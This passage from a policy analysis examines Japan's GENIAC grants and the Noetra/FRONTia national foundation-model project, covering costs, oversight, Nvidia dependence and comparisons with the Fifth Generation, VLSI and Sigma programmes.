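Newer projects have more specific tests. In July 2025, AI inside aimed for its voice model to meet the standards of Full-Duplex-Bench, which measures natural conversation, and Nomura Research Institute hoped to beat general commercial models at checking sales calls for breaches of the rules.

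Two members of the panel doubted that counting successful projects was enough. Atsushi Akisawa wanted METI to measure technical standards and competitiveness instead, and Emiko Hamada said good totals did not show whether the country had got what it expected. Both were judging the whole fund, but the criticism also applies to GENIAC, because 22 teams can each meet a target without making Japan more competitive.

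### Stopping a project and stopping the programme

ICOT's reviews did not change its central idea. GENIAC can easily drop a developer because funding ends after about six months. Outside experts review the fund's longer projects halfway through and score them out of 100. An average below 40 normally ends the project. If the average is between 40 and 60, the experts consider whether the project should continue.

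A failed project does not bar a company from later rounds. Turing, which develops self-driving technology, missed its target in round one but won support in the next two. Funding companies again after a failure may be sensible, since Turing's second project succeeded.

Ending GENIAC itself would be harder. The fund is due to close in fiscal 2029, but Wakabayashi urged METI to keep it going, and the ministry said it would consider an extension. METI has also added new kinds of support each year. Officials could not judge from the scores for individual projects whether the programme as a whole was still worth paying for.

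### Too little for each team

Critics who accept nearly all of this can still object that GENIAC may have avoided one large failure by paying for dozens of models that are each too small to matter. The average of ¥1.2 billion for the first seven winners is less than a three-hundredth of the state money Noetra is due to receive in a single year. TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for AI sovereignty are doomed, analyst says* argues that even government efforts are often tiny beside private ones, and that South Korea's vouchers, which help businesses use AI, are a better approach.

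South Korea has also tried concentrating its support, through a programme for national models that eliminates teams over time. After the programme had dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, a columnist in Herald Business asked whether such large public spending was necessary at all, given how quickly open models were improving.

GENIAC's supporters can answer that a model for reading construction plans does not need to compete with the best general LLM. Microsoft Japan's Ken Otani saw many round-one developers move towards specialised models, and expected customers to use different models for different jobs. Microsoft was selling computing to those developers, but the argument for specialised models is reasonable when a team has data nobody else can get. It is weaker for customer service or reading documents, where a better general model could overtake a specialised one within months.

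METI has partly accepted the objection. It told applicants for the robotics grants that it expected their results to feed into a separate national project to build one large multimodal model, a job it later gave to Noetra. This could keep the smaller teams' work from being scattered, but some of that work's value would then depend on a single company.

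## Is the one-trillion-yen Noetra project a closer match?

Noetra is a closer match in its organisation because, like ICOT, it brings together engineers from rival companies to build one system at the state's expense. It differs in its technology and in who might use it.

### One company and one research institute

NEDO chose Noetra and AIST for the work. METI calls their programme FRONTia, and it runs from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030. According to NEDO's project summary, Noetra builds the models and supplies them to users, while AIST leads exploratory research into theory and new model designs with institutes in Japan and abroad. AIST is also linked to the Fifth Generation project through the Electrotechnical Laboratory, which helped plan that project and became part of AIST in 2001.

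Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members and own most of it, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. The other 40 backers include banks, insurers, steelmakers, builders and machine-tool makers. The five companies that built ICOT's parallel inference machines (Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi, Oki and Toshiba) are all on the participant list Noetra published on 16 July 2026.

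In fiscal 2026 Noetra is starting its first model, which is meant to understand Japanese well, reason logically and follow instructions. By fiscal 2028 the company wants a model that handles text, images, video and sound together. Its goal for fiscal 2030 is "real-world native AI", which would also understand space and the physical properties of objects.

The early work will run on computers operated by Japanese providers. Noetra plans to start building its own data centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, in April 2027 and to open it in June 2028.

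NEDO's basic plan of March 2026 presents FRONTia as the next step after GENIAC. Noetra would give GENIAC's teams a Japanese model to build on instead of a foreign one, and a way to generate artificial training data. Noetra will release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to Japanese developers while the programme is still running.

FRONTia also concentrates risk that GENIAC spreads. The government's AI budget for fiscal 2026 is ¥502.7 billion, according to 内閣府's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, and this one project accounts for ¥387.3 billion, or 77%. The total omits programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate out, so the true proportion is somewhat lower.

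### What it costs

METI has committed up to ¥1 trillion over the five years. The first payment comes from government bonds issued to fund cuts in carbon emissions. NEDO justifies this by saying that Japan uses more and more AI and produces little of its own energy, so it should not leave the efficiency of its models to foreign developers. This is a strained argument for a 140-megawatt data centre, which at full power would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The argument would be stronger if many companies replaced wasteful models with an efficient Noetra model.

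The Fifth Generation project averaged about ¥4.9 billion a year. Noetra's ¥1 trillion averages ¥200 billion a year, about 41 times as much. Consumer prices in Japan have risen by roughly 30% since the late 1980s, so the old project's yearly budget would be about ¥6.4 billion in today's money, which lowers the ratio to about 31. Even after this adjustment, Noetra's first-year funding is more than five times the Fifth Generation project's total cost.

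The project may need more than ¥1 trillion. On 21 November 2026, Nikkei Asia put the cost at ¥1.8 trillion, attributed the increase to more expensive memory chips and the weak yen, and expected purchasing costs to rise further. The state pays for both the GPUs and the research, according to 孙's account of the report, so the treasury bears the increase. The 44 backers have invested a total of only about ¥1 billion, an average of ¥23 million each.

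Rising prices may not explain the whole increase. When Noetra announced the data centre, Tom's Hardware estimated that the computer racks would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion (roughly ¥310 billion to ¥430 billion at the time). If that was about right, their price would have to triple to add ¥800 billion. This supports a complaint in the Nikkei report that the first estimate was too optimistic.

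METI could raise its limit or have Noetra buy fewer chips. Buying fewer would make it harder to answer Hiyane's objection that 27,500 is already far too few.

### Side by side with ICOT

| | ICOT | Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers on loan from computer makers | Engineers on loan from core members, AIST, Preferred Networks and others |
| Who pays | MITI | The state, apart from about ¥1 billion |
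| Technology | Logic programming | Foundation models, with AIST exploring other designs |
| Hardware | Machines designed for the project | Nvidia's standard products |
| Customers | Few involved in planning | Many among the backers |
| Reviews | After each of three phases | Every year |

The project most resembles the Fifth Generation in who pays for it. GENIAC's companies share the cost of their projects, but NEDO is commissioning FRONTia outright. NEDO's reasons are that no Japanese company could easily afford so many GPUs alone, and that the market for a Japanese general-purpose model depends heavily on outside events, such as foreign governments' export rules. Japan is therefore partly buying insurance against losing access to foreign models. That is reasonable for a state to do, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because officials could explain weak demand by saying that Japan had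 not lost access yet.

The backers risk very little money. For a company of Honda's size, ¥23 million is a cheap way to monitor its rivals. The backers' engineers and data are worth far more than their shareholdings, so how much of each they contribute will be a better sign of commitment.

Noetra's choice of technology is safer than ICOT's. In 1982 nobody had shown that logic programming could support a general-purpose computer, whereas foundation models already have paying users. But models that control robots are less proven, and NEDO acknowledges that multimodal performance has no established benchmark. Noetra also has experienced people. Shinya Kato notes in IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) that Noetra's chief executive led the development of SoftBank's Sarashina models, and that the head of Preferred Networks, which built the PLaMo models, leads the joint research.

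### Will the backers use it?

Kato worries more about the 44 companies. The model needs data from their factories and other workplaces, but each company treats its own as a trade secret. He thinks Noetra must first settle where it will store the data, who can see it and how to protect it. Even then, each backer may push for a model that suits its own products, and the result could be "optimal for no one".

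TheCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* raises the same problem. Its author, Amit Eyal Govrin, thinks that if Noetra can pool rivals' data without revealing their secrets, other countries could copy its method. If it cannot, he expects "¥1 trillion of very sophisticated theater". Govrin runs a company that markets AI that its customers control, so he has an interest in promoting sovereignty, though not obviously in Noetra's failure.

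ICOT did not face this difficulty to the same degree, because its researchers could write logic programs without any manufacturer's production records. Noetra's closer ties to users are therefore an advantage only if the users share such records. They might do so because, as Asia Times suggests, Chinese competitors are moving into one industry after another and Japanese manufacturers cannot risk falling behind in AI for robots.

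Noetra's backers also have an alternative to its models. In the week of Noetra's announcement, three of them, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, committed to build on Nvidia's open robot models, Cosmos and GR00T. Nvidia (2026) expects Japanese developers to use these alongside Noetra's. A robot maker might, for example, use one model to simulate a factory and another to understand spoken instructions. But Noetra's models will not fully handle physical properties until fiscal 2030, and by then its backers may have spent four years building products around Nvidia's.

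### Can METI stop it?

On paper, METI and NEDO have more control than MITI had. Outside experts will test the released model every year, compare it with developments elsewhere, and decide whether the project should change its targets or continue at all. Chen (2026) also reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* that later funding depends on progress.

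The Next Web and theCUBE Research both report that the first two years of funding are guaranteed. NEDO's plan contains no such guarantee and calls for a review every year. If the reports are right, the early reviews can change the work but can hardly end it.

The order of spending matters more. The first year accounts for 39% of the ¥1 trillion. NEDO's formal mid-term evaluation is due in fiscal 2028, the year the data centre opens. Noetra will presumably have bought most of its chips by then. Officials could still save the cost of further research by stopping the project then, but they would already have made the largest purchase. They would at least own something useful, because GENIAC teams or other companies could rent standard GPUs, whereas nobody had much use for a spare parallel inference machine.

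The targets are also loose. The 1982 planners promised a specific number of inferences per second, which critics could check. NEDO has set no scores for its March 2029 and March 2031 targets, and will choose the benchmarks with METI and revisit them each year. It suggests assessing the wider benefits by looking at how much companies use the model and interviewing them. This flexibility makes sense because the field changes so quickly that a test fixed in 2026 would soon be useless. But it also lets officials lower a standard that Noetra is about to miss. Publishing each year's benchmark before the experts run it would reduce the temptation to do so.

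### Depending on Nvidia

Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, argues that Japanese companies take two risks when they rely on foreign LLMs. Confidential information could leave the country by accident, and a change in foreign law or international relations could cut off the service. Asia Times reports his example of a factory that could stop if a foreign supplier suddenly had to restrict the AI system controlling its production line.

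His example applies to online services. For a factory that runs a downloaded open model, Noetra's main benefit would be a supply of newer models if foreign developers stopped releasing theirs.

But Noetra will train its models on American chips. Nvidia is supplying the GPUs, central processors, networking and data centre design. This gives Noetra a large advantage over ICOT, because Nvidia spreads its development costs over customers around the world and AI engineers already know its software.

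Relying on Nvidia's chips exposes Noetra to the company's decisions and to American export rules. A restriction would not stop Tamba's factory, because a finished model and the chips already in Japan would keep running. It would affect Noetra later, when the project needed spare parts or the next generation of processors. NEDO wants a domestic model partly because foreign export rules could cut Japan off from foreign models, but the same rules could cut it off from the chips. A domestic model would protect Japan best if a cutoff came after June 2028 and before Noetra's chips were out of date.

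Kato describes the arrangement as between full independence and subordination, and warns that using Nvidia's technology could deepen the dependence. Govrin calls it "sovereignty with an asterisk". Both descriptions are fair, because Japan would control the models and the data, which is more than it controls when a company rents a foreign service, but would still need a foreign supplier to make better models.

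Preferred Networks' MN-Core processors are a domestic alternative, and the company plans to launch a new generation in 2027. Training Noetra's largest models on them would reduce dependence on Nvidia but bring back the PIM's problem of few buyers and little software. Running finished models on them would be a smaller job and a safer start. Preferred Networks and Toyota already plan to test the new processors with robots that need fast responses.

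### Does one failed project predict another?

MITI's record includes a success. From 1976 to 1980, it brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a consortium to develop very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts huge numbers of components on one chip. The state paid about ¥30 billion of the roughly ¥70 billion cost, and the companies paid the rest. Their joint laboratory worked mainly on shared problems, such as printing finer circuits and making purer silicon, and each company then designed and sold its own chips. At their peak in the 1980s, Japanese companies held as much as 80% of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

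Historians still disagree about how much of this MITI caused, since the companies were investing heavily anyway. The lead also did not last, and by the late 2010s Japan's share of the whole chip market had fallen below 10%, according to theCUBE Research.

The Sigma project went badly. MITI started it in 1985 because it expected a severe shortage of programmers. It spent about ¥25 billion over five years on standard workstations and shared tools intended to help software companies write programs faster. Meanwhile, commercial workstations improved quickly, and few companies adopted Sigma's tools.

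If the Fifth Generation project counts as a failure, one of the three programmes succeeded, which is weak evidence of how often such programmes succeed. Someone who starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then sees only the Fifth Generation project fail, should put the rate between about 1% and 84%, with 95% confidence. Adding the other two cases narrows the range only to between about 7% and 81%. Even this range assumes that the three are a fair sample of similar programmes, but people remember them because they turned out unusually well or badly.

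The cases are more useful for testing explanations. All five companies in the chip consortium are also in Noetra, and four of them built machines for ICOT, so the involvement of large established firms cannot by itself explain failure. How much those firms had at stake may explain more. They paid more than half the chip consortium's cost and already had memory chips to sell. Noetra's backers have paid almost nothing, and many will have to work out what to do with the model.

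Sigma is perhaps a more worrying precedent for Noetra than ICOT. Sigma used ordinary technology for a practical purpose, and software companies did need better tools, but they could get them sooner elsewhere.
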